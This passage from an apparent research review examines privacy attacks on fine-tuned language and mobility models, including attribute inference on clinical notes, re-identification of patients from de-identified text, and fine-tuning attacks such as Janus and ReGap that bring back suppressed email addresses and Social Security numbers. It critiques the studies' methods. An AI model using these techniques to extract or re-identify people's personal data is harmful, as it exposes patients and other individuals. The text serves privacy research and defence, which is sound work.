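For the medical test, the team fine-tuned models to summarise conversations between doctors and patients, using the 948 left after filtering. Software extracted the medical terms from each conversation, and the attacks used only these terms. The table shows the share of true terms that each attack found at false positive rates of 2% and 5%, after ten or more passes over the training data. The classifier is a benchmark that learns from labelled examples, which a real attacker would rarely have.

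| Attack | Llama 3 8B, 2% | Llama 3 8B, 5% | Qwen 2 7B, 2% | Qwen 2 7B, 5% | Mistral 7B, 2% | Mistral 7B, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 5.3% | 10.6% | 9.5% | 16.2% | 2.9% | 8.8% |
| PRISM | 4.4% | 11.5% | 4.3% | 11.0% | 4.2% | 11.3% |
| Classifier | 6.3% | 14.9% | 8.2% | 16.3% | 5.5% | 12.8% |

All three attacks did better than guessing. PRISM did better than the plain ratio on Mistral but much worse on Qwen, so the prior did not reliably reduce false alarms.

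The results depended heavily on how common a term was. Of the 1,034 distinct terms, 47% occurred only once. For these rare terms, the ratio test found 17.5% on Llama at a false positive rate of 2%, while PRISM found 2.8%, barely above guessing. For terms that occurred more than once, the ratio test found 2.5% and PRISM found 5.6%. This fits the formula, since PRISM gives low scores to terms that are unlikely under general models.

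The legal test used 748 criminal cases for training, with offences, sentences and personal details as the facts. The attacks were weaker than on the medical data. On Qwen, the AUROC was 0.61 for the ratio test, down from 0.67, and 0.55 for PRISM, down from 0.66. Rosenblatt and colleagues suggest that legal terms are already common in general text, so fine-tuning on a particular case has a less detectable effect on the model.

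### What the rates mean for 1,000 candidates

Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 candidate conditions, of which 100 are true. At the best rate for Qwen, 9.5% true positives and 2% false positives, the ratio test produces:

correct flags: 100 × 0.095 = 9.5

false flags: 900 × 0.02 = 18

About 35% of the flags are correct, compared with 10% for conditions picked at random. PRISM on Llama flags 11.5% of true conditions and 5% of false ones. Among 1,000 candidate conditions, 100 of them true, that gives 11.5 correct flags and 45 false ones, so about 20% of its flags are correct.

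A real patient is unlikely to have 100 of 1,000 conditions. If the patient has only ten, the ratio test on Qwen flags about one condition correctly and 20 incorrectly. Rosenblatt and colleagues argue that even a low detection rate matters if the attacker tests many people and acts only on the strongest results. An insurer that acted on every flag would mostly penalise people who don't have the flagged condition.

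### This patient or similar patients?

Medical knowledge alone could explain some of the published successes. In one, the attacker inferred atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from the patient's chest pain, shortness of breath and use of Coumadin and Cardizem, two drugs that doctors often prescribe for it. In another, the attacker inferred hypothyroidism from anxiety, arthritis, migraines and a nerve condition of the foot. That inference is harder to explain by medical knowledge alone.

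The results are hard to interpret because the team took the true terms from notes in the training data and the false ones from notes outside it. An attack could therefore score well by detecting that a term such as "brachial plexopathy" appeared somewhere in the training data, without linking it to the right patient. A stricter test would take a term from one training patient's record and check whether the attack also flags it for other training patients who don't have the condition.

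Rosenblatt and colleagues also tested an attacker who is mistaken about the patient by replacing 75% of the known facts with wrong ones. On a Llama model trained for one pass, PRISM's AUROC fell only from 0.68 to 0.65, and the ratio test's stayed at 0.54. The team presents this as evidence that the attack tolerates errors, and suggests that the model has learned associations between pairs of terms, in which case one or two correct facts might be enough.

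Wrong facts about the patient reduced PRISM's success only slightly. If the model had recognised the patient, they should have reduced it much more. Tonekaboni and colleagues used similar reasoning when they changed a patient's age to check for memorization. Wrong facts should also hurt an attack that relies on what is true of similar patients. The small drop therefore suggests that much of PRISM's success comes from the candidate terms themselves, regardless of the patient.

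On a three-billion-parameter Llama model trained with differential privacy at ε = 3, the ratio test found 0.9% of true terms at a false positive rate of 2%, which is worse than guessing. PRISM still found 4.0% and the classifier 4.4%. Differential privacy limits the influence of any single record, so what they still found probably comes mostly from general knowledge and patterns that many records share.

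The study shows that fine-tuning leaves detectable traces of the terms in the notes, but it is much weaker evidence that an attacker can learn which patient a term belongs to.

### Whether a guess from similar patients is a privacy harm

Researchers disagree about whether it matters if a model reveals a condition only because similar patients tend to have it. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) argue in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that this is not a breach. They give the example of Mr S, a 40-year-old smoker. Anyone who knows that smoking causes cancer can infer that his risk is raised, but researchers could have established that link before he was born. They argue that if this inference violated his privacy, all of science would be a privacy attack.

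Bun and colleagues were responding to a study that predicted people's ethnicity from their surname and address using US census data. The predictions were about as accurate with differential privacy applied to the data as without it. They consider this a success, because differential privacy is meant to hide individual answers while preserving statistical patterns. They also point out that the prediction changes when a person moves house, so it describes a relationship between names, places and ethnicity rather than the person.

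Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, accept the distinction but think that inference from patterns can still be a privacy risk. They attacked models trained on tables of personal data and compared the results with imputation, which fills in a missing value from other people's records without using the attacked model. In one test, the attacker picked the 100 people in a Texas dataset who seemed most likely to be Hispanic. The table shows the share of correct picks by how many other records the attacker had.

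| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, no model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Attack using the model's outputs | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Attack using the model's internals | 64% | 51% | 50% |

When the attacker had 5,000 records, access to the model added almost nothing. When the attacker had only 50, access to the model's internals doubled the share of correct picks, because the attacker could learn from the model what the missing records would have shown. The models tested were not language models, but the same could happen with a language model fine-tuned on a clinic's notes if the attacker knows little about the clinic's patients. Jayaraman and Evans found that differential privacy did not remove this risk.

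Mühlhoff, in *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*, goes further and counts such predictions as violations in themselves. In his account, someone violates a person's "predictive privacy" by using data about many other people to predict sensitive information about that person without their knowledge or against their will. US retailers, for example, have tried to work out from shopping records which customers are pregnant. A pregnant customer may reasonably object even if the retailer built the model without her data.

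Both sides have a point, but about different harms. Removing Elena Marsh's note from the clinic's training data would stop the model from revealing what it learned only from that note, but the model could still guess her condition from what it learned about thousands of other patients. A clinic could prevent that guess only by restricting who can use the model or how they can use its predictions.

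### Secrets about the whole training set

A model can also reveal facts about a group of patients without identifying any of them. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on online conversations between patients and doctors, using either the whole conversation or only the doctor's reply. They then tried to recover the share of patients with a given diagnosis, or the share who were women.

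The simplest attack needs only the model's text output. The attacker prompts the model with an opening like "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", generates thousands of conversations and counts how many involve the diagnosis. For Llama 3, the table shows how many percentage points the estimates were from the true share.

| Diagnosis | True share | Before fine-tuning | Trained on whole conversation | Trained on reply only |
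|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental disorder | 5.1% | 3.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Digestive disorder | 12.7% | 4.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Childbirth | 10.6% | 10.3 | 4.6 | 7.7 |

Fine-tuning made all the estimates more accurate, so the attack recovered more than the model already knew before fine-tuning. The estimates for childbirth were still poor, however. Huang and colleagues suspect that the original model's safety training made it avoid the subject.

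The share of women was easy to recover, with errors of about one percentage point, when the model had trained on whole conversations. When it had trained only on replies, the errors ranged from 6 to 24 points, because patients usually reveal their sex in the question.

An attacker who has similar conversations can do better in that case. Huang and colleagues trained about 35 other models on data with known shares of women, counted how often words such as "ovaries" appeared in the models' output, and used the counts to estimate the share of women in the target model's data. This reduced the errors to between 7 and 11 points.

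Revealing a secret about a group can harm an organisation or its patients collectively. A hospital may want to hide that it treats many patients with HIV, because of the stigma, and a company may want to hide that most of its customers have low incomes. If 95% of a hospital's patients have a mental disorder, anyone known to be a patient there very likely has one, whereas a share of 5% reveals little about any one patient.

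Defences designed to protect individual records are poorly suited to protecting confidential facts about a group. In a dataset of 50,000 conversations, removing one changes the share with a diagnosis by at most about 0.002 percentage points. Differential privacy can hide that change and still leave the overall share visible. Removing names doesn't help either, because the attack doesn't use them.

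Another defense is to change what the finished model tends to write. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, trained models further so that about half of the patients in their output were women, whatever the true share. With one version of this training, the average error of the simple attack rose from 3.5 to 17.4 percentage points, while the quality of the medical answers barely changed. The word-counting attack still had an error of only 6.9 points, about half the 13-point error from always guessing 50%.

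## Location: addresses, neighbourhoods and movements

Like a diagnosis, a person's whereabouts can come from their own record or from clues that point to them. There are three routes:

- *Recall of a stored place*: the model repeats an address, postcode or city from a training record.
- *Inference of an area*: someone uses a model to work out where a person lives from text that doesn't mention the place.
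- *Reconstruction of movements*: a model trained on location histories predicts where a particular person went.

The evidence on recall is mixed. Fine-tuning made Furukawa and Oprea's chat models name the right city more often, but it made one of Szep and colleagues' models recover far fewer postcodes. A full street address would be much stronger evidence of memorization than a city, because a house number is hard to infer from the rest of a record.

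### Another meaning of "location leakage"

*Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (Col and Chan, 2026) uses "location leakage" for a different problem, in which a model mentions the user's country in response to an unrelated request. Chat services often add the user's location to the prompt without showing the user. Col and Chan did the same for 193 countries, using 100 open-ended requests. When they asked for a metaphor about time and gave the user's location as Kiribati, a Qwen model wrote about a tide in Kiribati. Llama 3.1 named the country in 31.7% of its answers with the location in both the system instructions and a user profile, compared with 0.04% with no location in the prompt.

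The country came from the prompt, so these rates don't measure leakage from training data. A user who publishes such an answer could still reveal their country without noticing. When Col and Chan fine-tuned the models on neutral answers with LoRA, Llama's rate barely changed and Qwen's rose.

### Predicting a patient's borough

Clinical notes can point to a patient's home area even after software has removed the identifiers. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, collected 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They removed the identifiers with a program called Philter, then fine-tuned BERT, which had been trained only on general text, to predict from a note which of New York City's five boroughs the patient lived in, or whether they lived outside the city. For comparison, they tested the original notes and the diagnosis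 alone.

| What the model sees | AUROC for the borough |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guess) | 0.5000 |
| Diagnosis only | 0.5857 |
| De-identified note | 0.7835 |
| Note with identifiers | 0.8278 |

A diagnosis gives a weak clue to where a patient lives, because illness varies between neighbourhoods. Jiang and colleagues' maps of New York show that death rates in hospital, length of stay and the burden of chronic disease differ by postcode.

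The rest of the note adds much more. The researchers give the invented example of a pregnant patient who loves dressage. With her birth date and postcode removed, a reader can still infer that she is an adult woman who probably lives in a wealthy area. Jiang and colleagues explain this with a causal graph. A patient's identity affects their address, their medical condition and details such as hobbies, and all three affect what the doctor writes. De-identification cuts the direct link from the address to the note, but two indirect ones remain:

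note ← medical condition ← identity → address

note ← hobbies and other details ← identity → address

Removing the identifiers lowered the AUROC by only 0.0443. This doesn't establish Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that most of the risk comes from medical and apparently harmless content. If the original notes had usually stated the patient's address, the model should have picked the right borough almost every time. An AUROC of 0.8278 suggests that most notes didn't state the address, so there was little about the borough for Philter to remove.

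Some of the remaining signal may also come from place names that Philter missed, or from differences in wording between notes from the hospital system's three sites. The site is a good clue to the patient's borough. Even the three postcode digits that Safe Harbor usually allows can reveal the borough. For example, 112 covers Brooklyn.

Jiang and colleagues split the notes by patient, with 80% of patients for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, so the model could not have memorized where the test patients lived. It learned how notes differ between boroughs and used those differences to infer the boroughs of patients it had not seen. The information about each patient's home was in the note, and the attacker used the fine-tuned model to extract it.

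This still matters to a hospital that fine-tunes a text-generating model on de-identified notes. Li and colleagues' models reproduced long passages from hospital records, and an attacker could run a borough predictor on such a passage. Jiang and colleagues didn't test this combination.

### From a borough to one patient

A borough alone leaves far too many candidates, so Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate BERT for each of six attributes:

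- sex
- borough
- year of the note, from 2012 to 2021
- month of the note
- whether the income in the patient's postcode area is above or below the median
- public or private insurance

The six attributes are a rough substitute for sex, birth date and postcode, which together identify most Americans. With 1,000 training examples, the models already beat random guessing on all six. Sex was the easiest to predict, at over 99.7% accuracy, and the month gave the weakest signal.

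The attack has two steps. First, the attacker runs the models on a de-identified note and keeps the most likely answers for each attribute, such as Brooklyn and Queens for the borough. Then the attacker searches a patient database for everyone who matches on all six attributes and picks one of them at random. The chance of success is

P(right patient) = P(group contains the patient) × 1 / (size of the group)

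The attributes have 2 × 6 × 10 × 12 × 2 × 2 = 5,760 possible combinations. If 170,283 patients were spread evenly over them, each combination would match about 30 people. If an attacker's group of 30 contained the right patient 10% of the time, picking one person from it at random would identify that patient in 0.33% of attempts. Keeping more answers for each attribute makes the group more likely to include the patient but also larger.

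Jiang and colleagues tried every possible number of answers for each attribute, and the best setting gave a re-identification rate of 0.34%. An attacker who ignored the notes and guessed the most common values reached at most 0.0091%, so the models made the attack about 37 times as effective. For the roughly 17,000 test patients, that means about 58 correct picks instead of one or two. These figures are calculated probabilities, and the researchers did not produce a list of patients identified by name.

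The calculation assumes the attacker holds the full patient database. Jiang and colleagues mention voter lists as a source of personal data, but these contain names, addresses, birth dates and sex, not the month of a hospital visit or the type of insurance. To train the models, the attacker also needs similar notes labelled with the right answers. An employee of a hospital or insurer might have all this, but most outsiders would not.

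Jiang and colleagues acknowledge these assumptions but call 0.34% a conservative estimate, because a real attacker could use social media to narrow the group instead of picking at random. Searching social media would help when a note mentions an unusual job or hobby, but they didn't measure how much.

They also apply the rate to the 278 million people who live in US cities and estimate that over 800,000 are exposed. This doesn't follow, because the rate depends on the size of the database. With ten times as many patients, each group sharing the same six attributes would be about ten times as large, and the attacker would pick the right person about a tenth as often. For the same reason, patients of small clinics are easier to identify. At a clinic with 3,000 patients, a correct match on all six attributes could often leave a single candidate.

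Everyday writing contains similar clues to where people live. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), a collection of Reddit discussions about social groups, includes an estimate of each user's location. The estimates come from a model trained on the word choice, forums and posting times of users who had stated their location. The model first separates US users from others, then assigns each user to a US state, the District of Columbia or one of four world regions. A company that deletes addresses from its customer chats would still leave the clues in word choice and posting times.

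### Models trained on location histories

Mobility models predict a person's next location using records of where people go, collected by phone networks and apps. Their design is based on language models. They treat each place as a word and each journey as a sentence, and training makes the place that came next more probable. Unlike fine-tuned text models, they learn from codes for places, choose from a fixed list of locations, and cannot read or write sentences. Their results show what can happen when a model trains on movements, but don't tell us how often a fine-tuned chat model would reveal someone's home.

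*Where Have You Been?* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an early study of these risks, describes attacks on models that recommend the next place to visit. The study used New York check-ins from Foursquare (1,070 users and 4,556 places) and Gowalla (1,419 users and 2,559 places), two apps on which people recorded their visits. The models take a user number as part of their input, so an attacker can query them about a particular person.

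To find someone's most visited place, the attacker enters that person's number with a random current location, repeats this 50 times, and averages the model's scores for each place. In one test on the Foursquare data, the place with the highest average was correct for about 30% of users, compared with at most 0.04% for a random choice.

Random choice is too easy a comparison. A busy station could be the most visited place for many users, and an attacker who always named it would beat random choice without using the model. The model is also meant to recommend places that the user often visits. Cai and colleagues found that this attack worked best when the model had just finished learning and got worse with further training, while their other attacks improved. They suspect the attack draws on general patterns the model has learned, not on memorized visits.

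Their membership inference attacks give clearer evidence about individual records. To test whether a user's visit to a place was in the training data, they used LiRA, with 64 models trained with the visit and 64 without it. The attack did better than guessing and worked best for places that few other people had visited, so a visit to a small clinic is easier to detect than one to a major station.

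### What counts as memorizing a journey

*Secrets Everywhere* (Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck, 2026) audits seven mobility models and argues that location data needs its own definition of memorization. A stranger's phone number doesn't help predict other text, so if a language model gives it a high probability, the model has probably memorized it. But a mobility model needs a person's home location to predict where they will be at night, so a high probability for the right place could mean that the model is working as intended.

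Kouam and colleagues therefore check whether a model prefers a person's actual journey to journeys that follow the same pattern in other places. They distinguish three kinds of memorization:

- *Location memorization* concerns the places themselves. The comparison journeys have similar steps, where each step is the change in position, Δlᵢ = lᵢ − lᵢ₋₁. Two people who leave home at eight, travel five kilometres east and return at six have the same steps but different homes.
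- *Anchor-pair memorization* concerns the link between two regular places, usually home and work. The comparison journeys start from a similar home location and cover a similar commuting distance.
- *Segment memorization* concerns a short stretch of a journey. The researchers replace four hours of it with a plausible alternative, such as what the same person did at that time on another day.

They then rank the real journey against the comparison journeys by the probability the model assigns to each:

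preference = rank of the real journey / number of comparison journeys

A journey that ranks fifth against 100 others has a preference of 0.05. If the model did not favour the real journeys, the average preference would be about 0.5. Kouam and colleagues also report exposure, the measure used for text. With these definitions, exposure equals −log₂(preference), or 4.3 bits for this journey, so the two measures give the same information on different scales.

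The audit used three public datasets. The researchers recorded each person's location every half hour, cut the records into three-day journeys and trained each model on 2,000 of these journeys. The table shows location memorization in an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time.

| Dataset | People | Places | Median exposure | Journeys with a preference below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
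| Shanghai phone network | 6,132 | 2,939 cell towers | 1.79 bits | 21.8% |
| Shenzhen phone network | 78,591 | 965 cell towers | 4.19 bits | 67% |
| Smartphone app in a Japanese city | 99,610 | 30,785 squares of 500 metres | 5.64 bits | 88.9% |

By chance, about 10% of journeys would have a preference below 0.1, and the median exposure would be 1 bit. The model favoured its training journeys in all three datasets, though only modestly in Shanghai. In Shenzhen, the LSTM memorized places most, links between home and work less, and short segments least.

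These figures probably overstate memorization. Kouam and colleagues chose the training journeys by grouping similar journeys and taking the most central one from each group. A model might assign such a typical journey a higher probability than the others even without training on it. A comparison model trained on different journeys would show how much this affected the figures, but the audit didn't include one.

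A model's accuracy was a poor predictor of its leakage risk. The smallest neural network in the audit predicted the next location correctly only 32% of the time in Shenzhen, yet it had the highest average exposure of the seven models, at 5.07 bits. A larger model with 86.5% accuracy had the lowest, at 2.31 bits.

The LSTM memorized data more strongly for people who stayed put for long periods and kept returning to the same places. This is compatible with Cai and colleagues' finding that rarely visited places are the easiest to detect, because Kouam and colleagues looked at how often one person repeats a visit, while Cai and colleagues looked at how many other people go to a place. Someone who goes every week to a clinic that few others visit could be at risk for both reasons.

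### From a home to a workplace

Kouam and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows where a person lives and wants to find out where they work. The attacker tells the model that the person stayed at home from midnight until six in the morning and lets it continue the day, keeping the five most probable journeys. For each half hour of the working day, the researchers looked up where the person's real workplace ranked in the model's list of likely places. They averaged these ranks over the T half hours and the k = 5 journeys:

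score = (1/k) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ rankⱼₜ

A score of 1 would mean the model always put the right workplace first. The higher the score, the more places the attacker would have to check.

In Shanghai, workplaces tended to be easier to infer for people whose link between home and work the model had memorized more strongly. This relationship was much weaker in the other two datasets, where the groups with strong and weak memorization were in some cases almost indistinguishable. The study reports only how the scores relate to memorization, not the share of workplaces that the attack found, so its results don't show how likely the attack is to succeed.

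The datasets don't state where people work, so Kouam and colleagues also had to estimate workplaces, using the place each person visited most often during working hours. They had used the same estimate to fill gaps in the records before training, so the attack may have recovered some locations they had added themselves. A workplace could also rank highly because it is in a business district where many people from the same area work. To rule that out, the researchers would have to check whether the model ranks the same workplace just as highly for neighbours who work elsewhere.

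In a second attack, the attacker knew the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of a three-day journey and tried to recover the rest. Journeys that the model had memorized more strongly generally took fewer attempts to recover, but the difference was less clear in Shenzhen.

### Language models fine-tuned on movements

We found no direct test of whether a language model fine-tuned on check-ins or journeys reveals where people went, although one may exist. Kouam and colleagues left language models out of their audit because the ones they knew of predicted movements from a prompt, without fine-tuning on the location data. The closest work we found is *Membership Inference Attack against Large Language Model-based Recommendation Systems* (2025), which tests language models fine-tuned on data for recommendation in general, not location. The researchers knew of little earlier work on such attacks.

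A direct test would need a comparison model trained without the person's check-ins, because language models can predict some movements without any fine-tuning. Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2024), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Next Location Predictors*, tested more than 15 language models on three real datasets and found accuracies of up to 36.2%.

Researchers have done more testing on models that generate artificial journeys, which organisations can share in place of real ones. In *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation*, Bouras, Kontopoulos and colleagues (2026) ran membership inference attacks on four generators, none of them a language model. The AUROC was 0.70 for one generator and about 0.50 for the other three. The attacker had full access to each model's weights, so someone without that access would probably do no better. *M-STAR* (2025), which describes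 a generator that builds journeys step by step, reports attack success below 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

Some journey generators use language models, but their results don't show how much location data a fine-tuned model would leak. The method in *Chain-of-Planned-Behaviour Workflow Elicits Few-Shot Mobility Generation in LLMs* (2024) draws general information from just 200 real journeys. Membership inference attacks on it were right 50% to 52% of the time, which its developers expected because they hadn't trained the model on large numbers of journeys. A language model fine-tuned on thousands of people's check-ins would have far more opportunity to memorize them.

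Developers of generators also check whether the artificial journeys copy real ones. In *Large language model as user daily behavior data generator* (2025), more than 80% of the journeys generated for one dataset overlapped with real ones by less than half. Those journeys were not copied wholesale, but a much smaller overlap can identify someone. Bouras and colleagues cite an estimate that four points in place and time are enough to single out 95% of people. An artificial day could mostly differ from a real person's and still include their home, workplace and clinic at the right times.

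## Later training that brings back earlier personal data

Fine-tuning can expose people whose records are not in the fine-tuning data. The model an organisation starts from has already been trained on other text, which may include emails, court cases or hospital notes. A personal detail from that text can stop appearing in the model's answers and then return after the model is trained on other people's data.

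### How a detail can disappear from answers and return

Suppose a clinic's model has learned to complete "The phone number of Elena Marsh is" with her number. The probability of that answer is the product of two others: the probability that any phone number comes next, and the probability that it is hers if one does. With invented figures, they might change like this:

after training on the clinic's notes: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

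after more training on encyclopedia articles: 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006

after fine-tuning on ten other people's numbers: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27

Someone who tests the model at the second stage gets ordinary prose and may conclude that the number is gone. Training on the articles made phone numbers unlikely after any such sentence, but it weakened the link between Elena Marsh and her own number much less. Training on ten examples about strangers is enough to make the model answer with phone numbers again, and hers is still the most likely one. An exposure test, which ranks her number against other phone numbers, would have detected it at every stage.

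Models can lose earlier abilities during later training, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Researchers already knew that a little of the old training data can quickly restore a lost ability. *The Janus Interface* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2023) applied this finding to personal data.

### Restoring details with a few genuine pairs

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 on a collection containing personal details, then on Wikipedia articles until it almost never produced those details. To simulate an attacker who knows 30 real pairs from the collection, such as a name and an email address, they fine-tuned the model on those pairs and asked it for everyone else's details. The table shows the share of correct answers from the largest GPT-2, which has 1.6 billion parameters.

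| Detail | Before fine-tuning on the pairs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Enron email addresses, from a name | 0.11% | 35.19% |
| Addresses in the same emails outside Enron's domain, from a name | 0.19% | 3.71% |
| Places in European court cases, from a name | 0.22% | 6.16% |
| Social Security numbers, from a username | 0.06% | 2.08% |

Much of the 35% is probably guesswork. Many Enron addresses consist of the person's name and the company's domain, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate the result. On the 774-million-parameter model, fine-tuning on a single pair recovered 15% of the addresses, while putting five pairs in the prompt without fine-tuning recovered 18%. When the attacker's fine-tuning set contained only Yahoo addresses, nearly 90% of the addresses the model produced were also from Yahoo.

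The result for places is also weak evidence. A "place" here can be a whole country, and a model that has learned to answer with a country will often be right by naming a common one.

The Social Security numbers are the best evidence that forgotten details came back, because nobody can work out a nine-digit number from a username. Out of about 1,600, the model produced about one correct number before the attack and about 33 afterwards.

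Chen and colleagues compared the smallest GPT-2's internal representations of name and address pairs at each stage. After the Wikipedia training, most layers still represented the pairs much as before, and the last layer changed most. Fine-tuning on a few genuine pairs almost restored the last layer's earlier representations, even for pairs the attacker had not used. Fine-tuning on pairs from outside the training data or on random strings did not have this effect. The representations could also have become more similar because the model was producing email addresses again, so the comparison doesn't show that the model retained any particular address.

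The team then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service. After training on ten genuine Enron pairs, the model gave the correct address for 699 of 1,000 people, while prompts designed to get around its refusals produced none. Earlier research suggests that GPT-3.5 had trained on the Enron emails, but this is unconfirmed, so the 699 include an unknown number of guesses. Llama 2, fine-tuned on 100 pairs, gave no correct addresses. Chen and colleagues suggest that Meta had left the emails out of its training data. That would fit with GPT-3.5 having recalled addresses from its earlier training, but it is surprising that Llama 2 got none right, because 100 examples should have taught it enough about Enron's address format to guess a few.

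### Doing without genuine data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, tested ReGap, an attack that doesn't need genuine pairs of names and email addresses. The attacker has the model write email addresses for a list of names and keeps the 50 answers to which the model assigns the highest probability, without knowing whether they are right. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on these answers using LoRA.

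The test used 3,000 pairs of names and addresses from the Enron emails. Li and colleagues trained each model on the pairs and then on Wikipedia articles, and measured how many of 100 target addresses it produced when given the matching names. The table compares ReGap with fine-tuning on 50 randomly chosen answers from the model and with fine-tuning on 50 genuine pairs belonging to other people. All figures except those before the attack are averages of three runs.

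| Model | Before | Random answers | ReGap | Genuine pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 23% | 39.0% | 40.3% | 46.3% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 42% | 53.0% | 63.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 55% | 60.0% | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| OPT 1.3B | 21% | 23.3% | 30.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52% | 57.3% | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 40% | 50.3% | 53.3% | no matched run |

ReGap added between 6 and 21 percentage points. Choosing the most probable answers clearly helped on the two larger GPT-2 models but hardly helped on GPT-2 Small and the smaller Qwen, where random answers did nearly as well.

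The "before" figures are much higher than in the Janus experiments. The models already leaked most of what the attack could recover, so ReGap increased existing leakage.

### Recovery or better guessing?

Li and colleagues had created the names from the addresses, for example turning alice.smith@domain.com into "Alice Smith", so many targets were easy to guess. To measure this, the researchers trained a second GPT-2 Medium in the same way but without the 100 targets, and it still produced 13 of them.

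They then attached the LoRA matrices from the attack to both models. Recovery rose from 42% to 63% in the model that had once trained on the targets and stayed at 13% in the one that hadn't. If fine-tuning had only taught the model to guess Enron addresses better, the second model should have improved too.

But this control has a weakness. The researchers trained the LoRA matrices on the first model and moved them to the second without running the attack there. An update fitted to one model's weights may have less effect on another's. The second model scored exactly 13% in all three runs, and also in all three runs with matrices trained on random answers, so the updates may have barely affected its answers. Running the whole attack on the second model would show whether the transfer explains the result.

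Another control rules out the possibility that recovery rose because the model had written some of the target addresses itself and was then trained on them. Li and colleagues repeated the attack with invented names that matched nobody in the data. None of the model's 1,500 answers contained a target address, yet recovery still rose from 42% to 57.3% on GPT-2 Medium and from 55% to 69.0% on GPT-2 Large.

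Recovery was still 63% when the researchers shuffled the names in the fine-tuning examples, so that they no longer matched the answers the model had given for them. When the researchers removed the names from the questions, recovery was 41%, no better than before the attack. So the examples seem to work by making the model answer this kind of question again, as in the phone number example.

### Which details come back

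ReGap failed to recover details that cannot be inferred from other information. In one test, Li and colleagues paired invented names with addresses made of 12 random characters. The model produced 95% of the addresses after training on the pairs and 1% after the Wikipedia training, and the figure was still 1% after ReGap. A phone number or a patient identifier is more like these random strings than like a work email address. The attacker in the Janus study did recover Social Security numbers in a few cases, but had genuine pairs to train on.

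Results for addresses outside Enron's domain were almost as poor. In an earlier version of the attack with three rounds of fine-tuning, recovery rose from 46.0% to 46.7%. Fine-tuning on genuine pairs raised it to 80.7%, so the model still held many addresses that ReGap couldn't recover.

The highest ReGap score, 84%, came from a test on GPT-2 Large that used the senders' own display names. The model had produced 29% before the attack. But about half of the 50 answers selected for fine-tuning were correct target addresses that the model itself had generated, so this result shows how an attack can reinforce details that already leak.

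ReGap also had almost no effect after unlearning, which is training meant to suppress particular information. Recovery went from 71.0% to 71.3% after mild unlearning and stayed at 32.0% after a stronger version. The researchers tried only one unlearning method on one model. Their main results come from a single dataset of work emails, so they don't show how often a diagnosis or a home address would return.

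### Adding and removing other people's data

Personal details can also resurface during ordinary training, when no attacker has chosen the examples. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia articles, using each address once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the articles. They saved the model after each tenth of the training and had each saved version continue 25,000 short passages of web text.

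The model did not output some addresses soon after training on them but did so later, after training on other text. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorization, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorized addresses.

Later training text can bring back an email address if it contains parts of that address. If a model has trained on john.mccarthy@gmail.com, later training on text about other people named John or McCarthy makes it more likely to produce those parts. The researchers found 177 addresses that the model produced only after later training. They removed the text containing matching names and repeated that stage of the training, and the model then produced only ten of those addresses.

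Some of the 177 addresses would probably have disappeared after any change to the training text. In a separate test, the team replaced the later text with a new selection, and the four addresses it tracked surfaced in only 36% of the trials. Still, removing matching names eliminated 94% of the late addresses, which suggests that the overlap itself has an effect.

Adding people to the training data raised the risk of leakage for those already in it. Borkar and colleagues trained ten models from the same starting point, the first on 10% of the email addresses and the last on all of them. The last model leaked over seven times as many addresses from that first 10% as the first model did. The model trained on half of the addresses leaked 57 in total, and the model trained on all of them leaked 283. Part of this increase may come from better guessing, since a model that has seen more Enron addresses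 can invent more plausible ones.

Removing some people's data can also expose other people's. The researchers deleted every address they had extracted and fine-tuned the base model again on the remaining data. The same prompts then produced new addresses, and it took four rounds of deleting and retraining before they produced none. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also brought out new ones. To check whether this was due to chance differences between training runs, the team trained five more models without deleting anything. These revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained after deletions.

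The original model already gave the newly leaked addresses a higher probability than the addresses that never leaked. If john.mccarthy ranks first after a prompt and john.williams second, greedy decoding shows only john.mccarthy, and deleting it can make john.williams appear. A company that deletes a customer's data on request and retrains should therefore test the new model for leaks about everyone still in the data, as well as about that customer.

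### Training on text that a model wrote

Developers often fine-tune on generated text to avoid using real records. *Generated Data with Fake Privacy* (Akkus, Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this protects the people in a model's earlier training data. The researchers used Pythia models, whose training data included the Enron emails. They had the 12-billion-parameter model continue the openings of real emails, then fine-tuned three smaller Pythia models on the roughly 2,000 emails it generated.

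The researchers then asked the models for 1,000 people's email addresses. Fine-tuning raised the number recovered from 36 to 52 for the 410-million-parameter model, from 41 to 53 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, and from 48 to 58 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. These are the best results across several prompts and learning rates, and an address counted as recovered if it was similar enough to the real one.

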